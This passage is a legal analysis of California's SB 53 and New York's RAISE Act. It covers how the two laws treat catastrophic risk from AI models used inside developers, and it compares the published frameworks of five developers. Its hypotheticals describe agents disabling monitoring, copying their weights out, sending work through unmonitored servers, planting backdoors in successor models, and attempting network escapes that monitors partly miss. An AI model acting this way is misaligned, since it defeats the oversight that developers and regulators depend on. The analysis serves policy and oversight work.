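*Cyberattacks and crimes.* The main limit on this item is its condition on human oversight. A criminal gang that uses a stolen model to write its attack code, but chooses each target itself, is supervising the model, so the item does not apply even if the damage reaches ten billion dollars. The July draft would have covered this case as assistance in a cyberattack. Inside a company, whether the item applies depends largely on what counts as "meaningful" oversight. If staff review one in a thousand of an agent's actions, the developer can argue that humans oversee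 the agent, while a regulator can argue that nobody saw the action that caused the harm.

Murder and theft, two of the listed crimes, depend on a person's state of mind, but neither Act explains how to attribute a state of mind to a model. New York's Penal Law also calls theft larceny, which already includes extortion and taking property by false pretenses. This mismatch should cause little trouble, because a court can see what the legislature meant.

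*Evading control.* This is the broadest item and the one that matters most for internal use. It can apply even when no crime occurs and humans are overseeing the model. An agent that disables its own monitoring, ignores an order to stop or copies itself to an outside server would meet it. But "evading" suggests more than malfunctioning. If an agent that runs the cooling in a data centre misreads a sensor and starts a fire that kills 60 people, the number of deaths is high enough, but the definition probably doesn't cover the accident. The agent has not given weapons advice or evaded anybody's control, and a human who made the same mistake would not be guilty of murder.

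### The exclusions

A risk does not count if it comes from information that is publicly accessible in a "substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore disregard the risk of its model repeating a textbook, but it cannot cite a rival's chatbot as the public source. A harder case is a model that combines thirty published papers into one working set of instructions. The exclusion should not apply there, because the instructions do not exist in that form anywhere else, even though every fact in them is public. The committee's example supports this reading by contrasting a search engine that finds facts about pathogens with a model that synthesises them into guidance. The exclusion covers only information, so it does not help a developer whose agent takes harmful actions.

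The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. For example, a developer need not count the risk from a federal agency's use of a model in a lawful cyber operation. The exclusion does not mention state or foreign governments, and it is unclear whether it covers a company that runs its own model on an agency's behalf. That uncertainty matters more in New York, where the RAISE Act has no exception for federal contracts.

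The exclusion for other software applies when a frontier model runs with another program but does not materially contribute to the harm. It adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution.

Finally, a fall in the value of equity is not damage to property, so a 100 billion dollar drop in the value of a company's shares after a security breach does not count. Stealing the shares would be different, because the owner would lose property.

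### Five harms that could begin inside a company

| Harm | Size of harm | Single incident | Listed conduct | Catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies the model's weights | Depends on what the thief does | Yes, for each later attack | Yes for weapons help or autonomous crime; no if the thief directs the hacking | In part |
| An agent attacks outsiders from the company's network | Met above $1 billion in property | Yes | Yes, if no human meaningfully oversees it or it evades control | Yes |
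| Small thefts add up to over $1 billion | Met in total | Doubtful | Yes, theft | Probably not |
| A hidden flaw causes harm only in a later model | Can be met | Yes | Yes, if the later model is a frontier model and does something listed | Yes, if foreseeable |
| Executives use the model to gain political power | Usually not met | Unclear | No | No |

Weight theft is the hardest of these to classify. The definition covers storage, so poor security can create a catastrophic risk. But a human copying the weights doesn't count as a model evading control, and the theft itself doesn't kill anyone, so the company has to consider what a thief could do with the model afterwards. Because this risk comes mainly from storage, it belongs in the framework but usually not in the internal-use summary. It does belong in the summary if the company's use of the model made the theft possible, for example because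 attackers took over a coding agent that could read the weights. If the model copies itself out, the developer's loss of exclusive control over the weights might itself count as a loss of intangible property. That loss would be hard to value without relying on the company's share price, which the Acts exclude.

An attack by an internal system fits the definition best. An agent that breaks into a cloud provider and erases customers' records has carried out a cyberattack, and the records are property. If the damage is only $200 million, the event is not a catastrophe, but it can still reveal a catastrophic risk. The definition covers harm that might happen, so the company has to ask whether the same agent could have erased ten times as much.

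An AI agent might take $600 from each of two million accounts over eight months, for a total of $1.2 billion. California's July draft would have covered this as a scheme, and the original RAISE Act had no single-incident rule. Under the current text, a regulator would need to find one event behind all the thefts, such as a break-in at a payment processor. If the agent broke into each account separately, the developer has the better argument that the thefts were not a single incident.

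The definition of catastrophic risk can cover a flaw that one model passes to a later one. Suppose staff use a model to write training code for its successor, and the code contains a backdoor that lets the successor escape its controls a year later. The definition refers to the use of "a frontier model" and then to an incident involving "a frontier model", not "the frontier model", so the two can be different models. It also sets no time limit. However, if the successor is a small distilled model below the computing threshold, the incident does not involve a frontier model and the risk falls outside the definition. A developer can also argue that the risk was not foreseeable because it had no reason to expect a flaw that nobody could detect.

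No element of the definition addresses concentration of power. If executives used an unreleased model to plan a propaganda campaign and gain control over regulators, this would fall outside the definition because no one would die, no property would be lost, and the model would be following instructions. Using the model to plan a violent seizure of power that killed hundreds would also fall outside it, unless weapons of the listed kinds were involved, because humans would be directing the model and it would not be evading its developer. The committee's analysis quotes a warning that those in control of powerful systems may use them to suppress dissent, but the definition does not list this kind of harm.

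### How high the line should be

A numerical threshold in the statute gives outsiders a common measure of harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming. The reviewers found that the company had not defined "severe harm", so they defined it as more than one billion dollars in economic impact, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Their definition drew on the RAISE Act's figures and a scale from Britain's National Protective Security Authority.

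The high threshold also limits the work for companies and the state. SB 53's findings express concern about burdening smaller companies, and Anthropic argues in its letter in the committee's September analysis that the bill would formalise what leading developers already do. A threshold of, say, five deaths or ten million dollars would cover many ordinary product failures that other laws already address, and a newly staffed DIGIT would have trouble finding the serious cases among them.

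The argument that the definition is clear is weaker for risks than for disasters, because casualties can be counted after a disaster, but a company assessing a risk has to guess whether a failure could cause more than 50. Suppose an agent finds a password it was not supposed to have and uses it to keep a job running, without causing damage. One company's safety team might treat this as evidence that its agents could evade control on a larger scale and write an assessment, while another company might record it as a software bug. Both could defend their choice, but only the first would have an assessment to summarise for the state.

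*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes using expected harm instead, meaning the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Its method sets out scenarios for each type of danger, separates the harm AI adds from the harm that would occur without it, and links the estimate to indicators such as benchmark scores. A rising score could then prompt action before anyone was hurt. This would fix the odd result in the example of the two agents, where the larger expected loss fell outside the definition. But the estimates would depend on probabilities that nobody can measure well, and a company could easily choose ones that suit it.

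The incident rules partly fill the gap. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that a model's deceptive evasion of its developer's controls can be reportable before any harm occurs. But the evasion must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", so whether it is reportable also depends on how the developer interprets the definition of catastrophic risk.

A high casualty threshold need not screen out early warnings. The original RAISE Act set its threshold at 100 casualties, but it also required developers to report stolen weights or a critical failure of controls if the event gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. California's July draft set a threshold within one person of that figure and treated any unauthorised access to weights as a reportable incident. The final texts lowered the casualty threshold but dropped those broader triggers. They therefore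 lose early warnings less because of where the threshold is set than because most reports depend on harm that has already happened.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that an agency should be able to change which incidents developers must report. New York has partly done this, since DIGIT could arguably use its rulemaking power to require reports of stolen model weights or failed controls without changing the thresholds of 50 people and one billion dollars. California would need a new statute to make the same change.

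## What developers must publish about internal use

A large frontier developer's frontier AI framework is its public account of how it handles catastrophic risk. Both Acts define the framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". It covers the company's general procedures and does not have to name any model, so readers might not learn from it which unreleased models staff are using or what for.

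### A duty to describe and then comply

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. Three concern internal use or unreleased models: the review before extensive internal use, the security of unreleased weights, and the management of catastrophic risk from internal use. The other seven are recognised standards, thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations, outside assessors, updates to the framework, incident response and internal governance. All ten apply to the developer's frontier models, including those it never releases.

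A developer violates this duty if it publishes no framework, omits a required subject, fails to do what its framework describes, or makes a materially misleading statement about its compliance. Describing a weak approach and following it does not violate the duty because, as Maheshwari and colleagues point out, neither Act sets a minimum standard for the framework. Penalties are up to $1 million per violation in California, and up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one in New York.

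A company's lawyers have a reason to prefer vague wording in its framework. Suppose one company promises that its security team will review every alert from its internal coding agents within 24 hours, and another promises to monitor its agents "as appropriate". The first company clearly breaks its framework if its reviewers fall a day behind over a holiday weekend, while the second could review nothing for a month and still argue that this was appropriate.

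The framework must contain protocols for assessing and managing risk, so a company that wrote only that it trusts its engineers would probably not comply. The ban on misleading statements also applies to a company that claims to monitor carefully but does no monitoring, although both Acts excuse statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. But if a company has some protocol and follows it, the text contains no standard a court could use to find the protocol too weak. SB 53's findings express the hope that developers will take due care, but no operative provision requires it.

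Supporters count this freedom as a strength. Anthropic praised SB 53 for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures", and argues that the law should not lock in technical methods that may soon be out of date. This worry is reasonable for internal use because companies are still working out how to supervise large numbers of AI agents. However, the Acts demand less than companies had already promised voluntarily. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, includes commitments to halt deployment, or even development, if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. Neither commitment is among the ten subjects. A framework must describe the review that accompanies a decision to use a model extensively, but not what result would stop that use.

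California and New York require frameworks that cover the same ten subjects, but the requirements are not identical, contrary to the conclusion of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" the subjects, while the New York State Senate's text requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A company can describe its approach by stating its aims, but describing how it handles something means describing its current practice. New York's Attorney General could therefore argue that a few pages of generalities are not the "compliant document" that the Act requires. That argument is weaker in California. DIGIT could strengthen the New York argument with a rule on how much detail is enough.

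It is also unclear what counts as a developer breaking its own framework, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes. The question has already come up, and Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog's claim that OpenAI violated SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes the claim.

### The items on internal use

*Review before extensive use.* The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or to use it extensively inside the company. Because the review is part of the decision, it should come before the use. The item does not prescribe a particular test or specify who must carry out the review. The Acts do not define "extensively", so a developer can define it in its own framework and would then have to comply with that definition.

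*Security of unreleased weights.* This item covers practices to protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". "Unreleased" most naturally describes the weights rather than the model, so the item still applies when customers use a model through the company's servers. It stops applying when the company publishes the weights for anyone to download.

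A harder case is an agent that copies its own weights to an outside server, because the developer could argue that a model is not a "party", a word that neither Act defines. That argument would make little difference if the agent was doing the company's work at the time, because the framework must separately address the risk that a model evades control during internal use.

*Catastrophic risk from internal use.* The last item requires the developer to describe how it assesses and manages this risk, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". The Acts do not define oversight mechanisms, but the term naturally covers automated monitors, human approval steps, and limits on what an agent can access. An agent can circumvent oversight without deceit, for example by sending its work through a server that the monitoring system does not cover.

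The word "including" makes circumvention one example among others, so a framework that covered only models escaping supervision would be incomplete. It would omit, for instance, the risk of an employee getting weapons advice from a helpful-only model.

### Reviews, changes and redactions

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It does not have to publish the results of the review, so a framework could stay the same for years while the company's models and the work it gives them change.

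When a developer makes a material modification to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic argues that SB 53 "ensures these commitments can't be abandoned quietly later", but a company can still weaken its framework openly without anyone's approval. Neither Act sets a standard for the justification, so "We concluded that the earlier safeguard slowed our research" would appear to be enough. The company must still explain itself to journalists, employees and regulators, which can deter a company that cares about its reputation.

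The notice is less useful for internal use because it can come after the change. Suppose a company's framework requires human approval before an agent can change training code. On 1 March the company drops that requirement, on 2 March it gives a new model access to the code, and on 31 March it publishes the change. For most of a month, outsiders would be relying on a safeguard that no longer existed. A regulator could argue that the company broke its framework during March, because it must comply with the framework it has published. The company would answer that under the Acts a developer makes a modification and then publishes it, which suggests that the new version already applied. The text slightly favors the company, since the 30 days allowed for publication would otherwise have little purpose.

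Developers can also redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. The published version must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those same concerns allow, and the developer must keep the full text for five years. For instance, a company might publish that it automatically suspends an agent after certain kinds of behaviour but redact the list of those behaviours. This is a sensible redaction because the list would help anyone trying to avoid the suspension. The redacted passage is still part of the framework, so the company presumably has to comply with it.

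Neither Act requires the developer to send the unredacted text to the state. The Attorney General could seek it in a lawsuit, and DIGIT could use its rulemaking power to ask for it. A company that wants to keep a safeguard secret can describe it in general terms, which is simpler than redacting because there are no redactions to justify.

### Why the transparency report does not fill the gap

The framework describes procedures, while the transparency report describes a particular model. A frontier developer must publish the report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large frontier developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps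 it took under its framework.

These requirements apply only to models deployed to a third party, so a company never has to publish a report on a model that only it uses. A developer that kept its strongest model for its own engineers and sold a weaker one would have to publish test results only for the weaker model.

For models that do reach customers, the report may come weeks after internal use begins. Maheshwari and colleagues say Mythos Preview was in use inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026 and was announced on 7 April. Anthropic did not have to publish anything about the model in those six weeks.

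Later changes to a model used in-house do not trigger a report either. The framework must explain how the developer decides that it has modified a model enough to require a new report, but the report is due only if the developer deploys the modified version. A company could release a model in January and keep training its own copy until June without publishing anything about the differences. Kwon and Casper add that SB 53 does not define which changes to a system call for updated disclosures between reporting periods. Some of the most important changes do not alter the model, such as giving an agent the passwords to the company's production servers, which makes it much more dangerous.

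At release, a large developer must publish a summary of the assessments of catastrophic risk "from the frontier model" that it conducted under its framework. It is unclear whether this summary must include earlier assessments of internal use of the same model. One could read the duty that way, because the framework must cover internal use and the quoted words do not distinguish between risk from customers' use and risk from staff use.

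California's legislative history supports the opposite reading. The September analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) reports that late amendments removed risk assessments of models used for internal purposes from the public disclosure requirements and made summaries of those assessments confidential. The legislature therefore knew that the public would not see these assessments, and a court would hesitate to read a general phrase as requiring their publication. A regulator could still argue, more narrowly, that the amendment protects models that are only in internal use, and that once a company releases a model, its assessments are no longer entitled to the same secrecy. Meta has voluntarily gone some way in this direction. Under its framework, the report published with a release will include evidence of risks observed during earlier deployments,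 including internal ones.

### Five published frameworks

The framework is therefore the only document about catastrophic risk that a developer must publish for a model it keeps inside the company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have all published frameworks, but they differ on what kind of document a framework is.

Anthropic and OpenAI each have one document for legal compliance and another for their own policy. According to its page on voluntary commitments, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. It describes its older Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and says the policy may go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI (2026) announced its compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May. The *Frontier Governance Framework* identifies itself as the framework that SB 53 requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out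 the company's own approach, and the latest version consulted here is from April 2025.

The split matters because the Acts penalise a developer for breaking its "own frontier AI framework". The *Preparedness Framework* promises safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" capability level, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it. This promise covers internal use, but OpenAI could argue that it is not part of the document SB 53 enforces.

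A regulator could answer that the Acts define a framework by its content, not its label. Any documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk fit the definition, and OpenAI writes that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". Even if that argument fails, the ban on misleading statements still applies to the voluntary policies, since it covers anything a developer states about its management of catastrophic risk. A company can also limit what it promises in a voluntary policy. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry and does not commit unconditionally to following those recommendations.

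The comparison below uses one document for each of the other three companies: Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, dated 17 April; the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*; and xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect from 30 June. The Anthropic row is based on the company's own summaries of its framework.

| Developer | What triggers an assessment | Who decides | Threats named | Safeguards relevant to internal use | Use in AI research |
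|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Summaries mention capability tiers but no trigger | Not in the summaries | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | Protection of weights | Not in the summaries |
| OpenAI | Deployment, with internal deployment covered "in some cases" | Safety Advisory Group recommends and leadership decides, under the *Preparedness Framework* | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Encrypted weights; restricted access; models run in sandboxes | Only as a risk of self-improvement |
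| Google | First external deployment; checks on later versions after training | Internal governance function | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Security of weights; mitigations for some "high-risk internal deployment" | Yes, as a risk category |
| Meta | Planned deployment, including internal; "regularly" for internal use | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Cyber; chemical and biological threats; loss of control | Security measures that depend on the model's risk level; monitoring | Not in its rules on assessment and reporting |
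| xAI | Once a year; optional checks after certain events | No person or body named | Cyber; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Encrypted weights; access by role; real-time monitoring | No |

Developers still test models mainly before releasing them to customers. Google conducts its full capability assessment before a new model's first external deployment, and xAI requires its evaluations before public release. Meta comes closest to addressing the statutory item on extensive internal use. It lists internal deployment among the kinds of deployment it plans for, so its promise to assess the remaining risk "before deployment" covers internal use on a plain reading.

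OpenAI's scope is narrower. Its assessment process covers externally deployed models, but covers internal deployment only "in some cases", which OpenAI does not specify, and then only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. SB 53 gives circumvention as one example of a risk from internal use, but OpenAI makes it the only one, so the process as described would not cover an employee who misuses an unrestricted model. OpenAI could argue with some force that this is enough, because SB 53 requires a developer to describe its approach and sets no minimum. But that reading would let a developer satisfy an item by describing how it deals with a small part of it.

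Google's framework openly excludes internal use from some safeguards against misuse. If a model reaches a dangerous level of capability for misuse, such as help with weapons, Google requires deployment mitigations "only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development", though it still requires security for the weights. If the model reaches a critical level of capability in AI research, Google requires deployment mitigations for "high-risk internal deployment" too. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the previous year's version required reviews for large-scale internal rollouts. Outsiders can judge scale more easily than risk, so the newer wording gives the company more discretion. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, praises its higher security standard but says the new governance section is thin and the framework still depends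 on internal judgment.

xAI's June text never mentions internal use. The nearest it comes is a provision that xAI "may" run a smaller evaluation if a model's use in its own systems materially increases risk. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December, stated that it complied with SB 53 and referred to the Act's definition of catastrophic risk. The June version contains neither statement and takes its terms from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Dropping the claim does not itself break the law, because compliance depends on the contents. But a reader looking for xAI's approach to catastrophic risk from internal use has to piece it together from general passages on loss of control and security.

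The companies largely agree on which threats to name. Meta's list leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, which the legal definition of catastrophic risk includes. Meta could argue that its models pose no material risk in those areas. OpenAI lists these weapons but concentrates its safeguards on biological and chemical threats, explaining that building a nuclear weapon requires classified knowledge and materials that are hard to obtain.

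Google covers a developer's own research most fully. It reasons that outsiders may try harder than Google to draw out a model's ability to help with an attack, but are unlikely to put more effort into AI research than Google does. It therefore allows itself to judge a model's research ability partly by how much Google's own work has sped up, so internal use provides evidence as well as posing a risk.

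### Which promises a company could break

A promise is specific enough to break if the company's records could prove that the company had not kept it. Many passages on internal use fail this test because they depend on words such as "may", "as appropriate" or "acceptable". xAI could ignore every event on its list of optional triggers without breaking its framework. Google promises a recommended level of security for the weights of its most capable models, or whatever level it "otherwise" assesses as adequate.

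The firmest promises are about model weights. OpenAI and xAI both state that they encrypt them, so keeping an unencrypted copy on an engineer's machine would break that promise. OpenAI also writes that it runs models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) "with restricted egress by default", meaning that a model cannot freely connect to the outside. Running an agent without a sandbox would break this promise, but "by default" allows for exceptions in which a model can connect. OpenAI also cites outside audits and a security certification, which are the easiest of its claims to check because other organisations issue them.

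Some procedural promises are also firm. xAI commits to a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. OpenAI promises to document why it accepts a model's risks and what might make that justification fail, so a missing document would be a breach for any model within the framework's scope. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk must assign each model a risk level before the company considers deploying it.

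Google makes the most substantial promise about internal use. When a model reaches one of the critical levels for AI research in Google's framework, Google must use a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) to help determine that the remaining risk is acceptable before any high-risk internal deployment. Deploying such a model internally without a safety case would break the framework, unless Google had classed the deployment as low-risk.

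Nearly all of these breaches would be visible only to employees. A breach of Meta's promise to include evidence from internal deployments in its release reports would be an exception, because anyone can check the reports for that evidence. This check is not possible for a model that Meta never releases.

Neither OpenAI nor xAI states how many users, or what kind of access, would make internal use extensive. A company could easily set such a threshold. For example, if it defined extensive use as use by more than 200 people, it would have to complete its review before giving the 201st person access, and its access logs would show whether it had.

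## The confidential summary of internal-use assessments

Outsiders can read a developer's framework but can rarely check whether the company follows it. The state also receives the developer's confidential summaries of its internal-use assessments. These summaries are the only regular reports the Acts require for a model that never reaches customers.

### The duty, word by word

According to AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the developer must send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". The duty covers every frontier model the developer has, released or not. The text the New York State Senate (2026) printed on 8 January uses the same words but names New York's office, DIGIT, as the recipient.

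The developer sends the state only a summary and keeps the full assessment and the test results behind it. Kwon and Casper cite this as one reason regulators know so little about internal systems. Neither Act expressly lets the state ask for the full assessment, though DIGIT could try to obtain it through its rulemaking power. The Acts also do not require the developer to preserve it. The five-year retention rule covers only passages that a developer redacts from documents it publishes. The developer does not publish the assessment, and could delete it after sending the summary without breaking that rule.

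The word *any* makes the duty broad. A transparency report has to summarise only the assessments that a developer conducted "pursuant to" its framework, but the confidential summary must also cover assessments done outside the framework, such as a consultant's study or a one-off review by the security team. OpenAI's framework, for example, applies its assessment process to internal deployment only in some cases. If OpenAI assesses the catastrophic risk of an internal deployment outside those cases, it must still give the state a summary.

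Neither Act defines *assessment*. In ordinary usage it means a considered judgment reached by some method, which would include a forty-page evaluation and exclude a passing remark in a chat channel. Suppose a security engineer writes a two-page memo arguing that the company's coding agents could take down a cloud provider. The memo weighs evidence and reaches a conclusion, so it should count, especially in California, where courts must construe the Act liberally. But a company that wants to report less can encourage its staff to raise such worries in conversation instead of in writing.

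The duty to report assessments *of catastrophic risk* probably includes those that found no material risk. A developer could argue otherwise, since the law defines a catastrophic risk as a material one. But the Acts describe the submission channel as one for assessments of "the potential for catastrophic risk", and a company can assess that potential and find no material risk. Such assessments are also useful to the state because they show which dangers the company looked for.

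The risk must result from *internal use*, which the law does not define. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025), a law-firm commentary, suggests that the term may refer to updates or modifications to a model. On that reading, a company that gave an unchanged model to thousands of engineers would have nothing to summarise. The suggestion fits the text poorly. The legislature wrote "substantially modified" where it meant changes to a model, and the framework's item on internal use covers managing risks such as a model circumventing oversight, whether or not anyone has changed the model.

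### Whether a developer must assess at all

This provision requires the developer only to transmit a summary of any assessments of internal use it made during the period. If it made none, it has nothing to summarise and has not violated the provision.

Only a developer's own framework, which it must follow, can require it to do an assessment. Suppose one company commits in its framework to an assessment every quarter, another commits to one whenever its safety team sees a need, and neither does one in the spring. The first has broken its framework and the second probably has not, but neither owes the state a summary for the spring.

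Some readers think the Acts impose a stronger duty. Maheshwari and colleagues write that the laws require developers "to produce internal use risk reports" on their safeguards and the remaining risks. O'Melveny, a law firm, comes close to this view, writing that large developers must report their risk assessments to Cal OES "on a recurring basis". If they are right, every large developer must give the state a substantive account every three months, even if it would not otherwise have written one.

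There are good arguments for this reading. A three-month schedule would be odd if developers might have nothing to send. The framework must describe how the company reviews its assessments before it uses a model extensively, so both legislatures assumed that assessments would exist. SB 53's findings call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and a court that construed the Act liberally might give that finding some weight.

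The wording of the Acts nonetheless weighs against reading the summary requirement as a duty to carry out assessments. Where the legislatures wanted a developer to create a document, they required it to "write" a framework or to publish a transparency report "containing" a list of items. For internal-use assessments, they required it only to pass on a summary of "any" assessment. Bennett's September analysis for the Assembly's privacy committee describes SB 53 as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. A developer can't answer that it does not assess them, because the Act defines a framework as protocols that include assessment, but it can decide how often and how thoroughly to assess them. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to assess, before deployment, whether a model could cause critical harm and to retain the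 results. Bennett calls SB 53 much narrower.

The three-month schedule also makes some sense, because legislators could expect the largest developers to keep producing assessments, as several already did, and set how often they should be passed on. Maheshwari and colleagues therefore describe what the legislatures probably expected, which is more than they required. To penalise a company for not making an assessment, an attorney general would have to rely on what the company promised in its framework.

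If Cal OES hears nothing from a company for three months, it cannot easily tell whether the company made no assessment, chose a longer schedule, or broke the law. Neither Act requires companies to give notice when they have nothing to report. DIGIT could require this by rule, which would put almost no burden on companies.

The conditional duty also makes a careful company look worse than a careless one. A company that assesses its agents every month may send the state a dozen summaries of possible risks each year, while a competitor that does no assessments sends none.

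### What goes into a summary

Neither Act prescribes the contents, length or method of a confidential summary, although both list what an incident report and a transparency report must contain. The summary does not have to state which model was assessed, how many staff or agents use it, which systems it can reach or who made the assessment.

Suppose a company tests whether its coding agents will try to leave their assigned part of the network. In 1,000 trials the agents try 40 times, and the monitoring system catches 38 of the attempts. The company concludes that its agents are unlikely to evade control on a catastrophic scale. If the company runs 50,000 agent sessions a week and the same rates hold, an official given these figures in a summary could work out that agents make about 2,000 attempts a week and that about 100 go unnoticed. The official could not work this out from a summary that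 said only that the company studied the risk and found its monitoring adequate.

Both documents are summaries in the ordinary sense. The ban on materially misleading statements would prohibit a summary that called the monitoring perfect, but the company can defend "adequate" as a judgment. A document that did not convey even the main finding would arguably not be a summary, and in New York the Attorney General can seek penalties when a developer fails to transmit a "compliant document". Neither Act sets a clearer minimum for what a summary must contain.

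Maheshwari and colleagues wrote their guide partly to fill this gap. They ask a company to report on the danger from models that misbehave on their own initiative and from employees or contractors who abuse their access to a model. For each, they ask about means, motive and opportunity, a scheme familiar from criminal investigations.

| Source of danger | Means | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
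| A model misbehaves | Scores on software engineering and AI research tests; ability to reason covertly | Behaviour in tests that offer a tempting chance to misbehave; logs of actual misbehaviour | What the model can access; how staff monitor it; results of security tests |
| An insider misuses a model | How much more help the model gives than public ones; resistance to attempts to bypass its safeguards | Staff vetting; records of security violations | Number of people at each level of access; logging |

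Harm requires all three factors, so a company can argue that a model is safe to use by showing that one is missing. A highly capable model with no network access and no way to change code has the means but little opportunity. This structure also helps the state, because an official can see which factor the company is relying on and ask about it. If the argument rests on the model's lack of access, for example, the office knows that the risk will change when the company connects the model to its code.

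Maheshwari and colleagues acknowledge that their guide goes beyond the legal minimum in several respects, but a company that relied on it alone could still omit assessments that the Acts require it to summarise. They advise that reports can generally focus on the most capable or highest-risk internal model, whereas under the Acts a developer that has assessed three models must summarise all three assessments. The guide also leaves out outside hackers unless they work with an insider, as well as errors that a model makes because a task exceeds its abilities. If a company has assessed whether hackers could take over its coding agents and use them for a catastrophic attack, that assessment belongs in the summary even if the guide does not cover it.

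A regulator can prescribe what a report must contain, as the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI shows. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, companies that sign the code must tell the European AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop or oversee other models, and what security measures they have taken. But Kwon and Casper note that the detailed reports are due when a company places a model on the market. For a model that stays in-house, the main document is again a high-level framework.

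DIGIT could write a similar list for New York under its rulemaking power. Cal OES has only a duty to set up a mechanism for submission. It could build a portal with fields for the model's name and number of users, but SB 53 gives it no clear authority to require developers to fill them in.

### Every three months, or another schedule

Both Acts set a default schedule of every three months and allow "another reasonable schedule". In California, the developer specifies that schedule and notifies Cal OES in writing. Cal OES does not have to approve it and has no express power to refuse it. In New York, the developer requests another schedule, which takes effect only if DIGIT agrees. Until then, the three-month default applies.

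The only limit on a Californian developer's choice of schedule is that it must be "reasonable". Suppose a company tells Cal OES that it will send its summaries once a year. It could point out that the Act requires only a yearly review of the framework. The state could answer that a year is far too long when a model can go from first internal use to public announcement in six weeks, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview did. The state's position is also supported by the legislature's default of three months. The dispute would have to go to court, and the Attorney General might not think it worth a lawsuit.

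A company that must report quarterly to New York saves little work by having a longer schedule in California, since it could send the same document to both offices. DIGIT's power to refuse a longer schedule could therefore determine how often companies report in both states. If a company keeps a model entirely outside New York, only California's more permissive rule applies to that model.

Even a quarterly summary can arrive months after the assessment it covers. New York's guidance allows 30 days after each calendar quarter, so a developer that completes an assessment on 1 January 2027 and starts using the model internally the next day need not send DIGIT a summary until 30 April, 119 days after the assessment. Under the same timetable in 2026, a summary covering Mythos Preview's first weeks of use inside Anthropic could have reached the state on 30 April, 23 days after the company announced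 the model.

Maheshwari and colleagues propose instead that a developer write a report whenever it puts a substantially more capable or riskier model into internal use, and argue in it that the use is safe. California's clause may be flexible enough for a developer to adopt this as its schedule, although "schedule" suggests dates more than events. It would be better for the state to receive both a summary at the start of each major internal deployment and a quarterly summary of everything else.

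The schedule determines when a developer sends summaries but not when it assesses risk. In its framework, xAI commits to a full risk assessment of its frontier models once a year. If it carried out no others, it would have something new to summarise in only one quarter a year. The more natural reading is that each summary covers the assessments made since the previous summary. But a regulator might argue that a developer must summarise an old assessment again each quarter for as long as it relies on it, and the wording permits that reading.

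Before the bill passed, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet called the three-month schedule "unnecessary" in a joint letter that Bennett's September analysis quotes. This objection has little force against the final text, which lets each developer substitute another reasonable schedule by writing to Cal OES.

### What the state can do with a summary

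Both states must keep the summaries confidential, but New York's office can do more with them.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who may see a summary | Personnel with a "specific need to know" | Personnel "authorized to know" |
| Duty to review | For incident reports only | For incident reports only |
| Power to forward | Names incident reports and employee reports, not summaries | Covers summaries |
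| Public-records law | Exempt | Exempt, though the clause cites the wrong section |
| Yearly report by the office | Incidents | Incidents and anything else the office considers relevant to frontier model safety |
| Replacement by federal reporting | Not possible | Not possible |

Under California's Act, Cal OES "shall review" the incident reports that developers send and "may review" those from the public. The Act has no such provision for internal-use summaries. It doesn't forbid officials to read them, and its rule on access implies that some people will need to. But Cal OES could file every summary unread without breaching an express duty, and so could DIGIT. Reading the summaries well also takes technical staff, and neither Act requires the office to assign any to the task.

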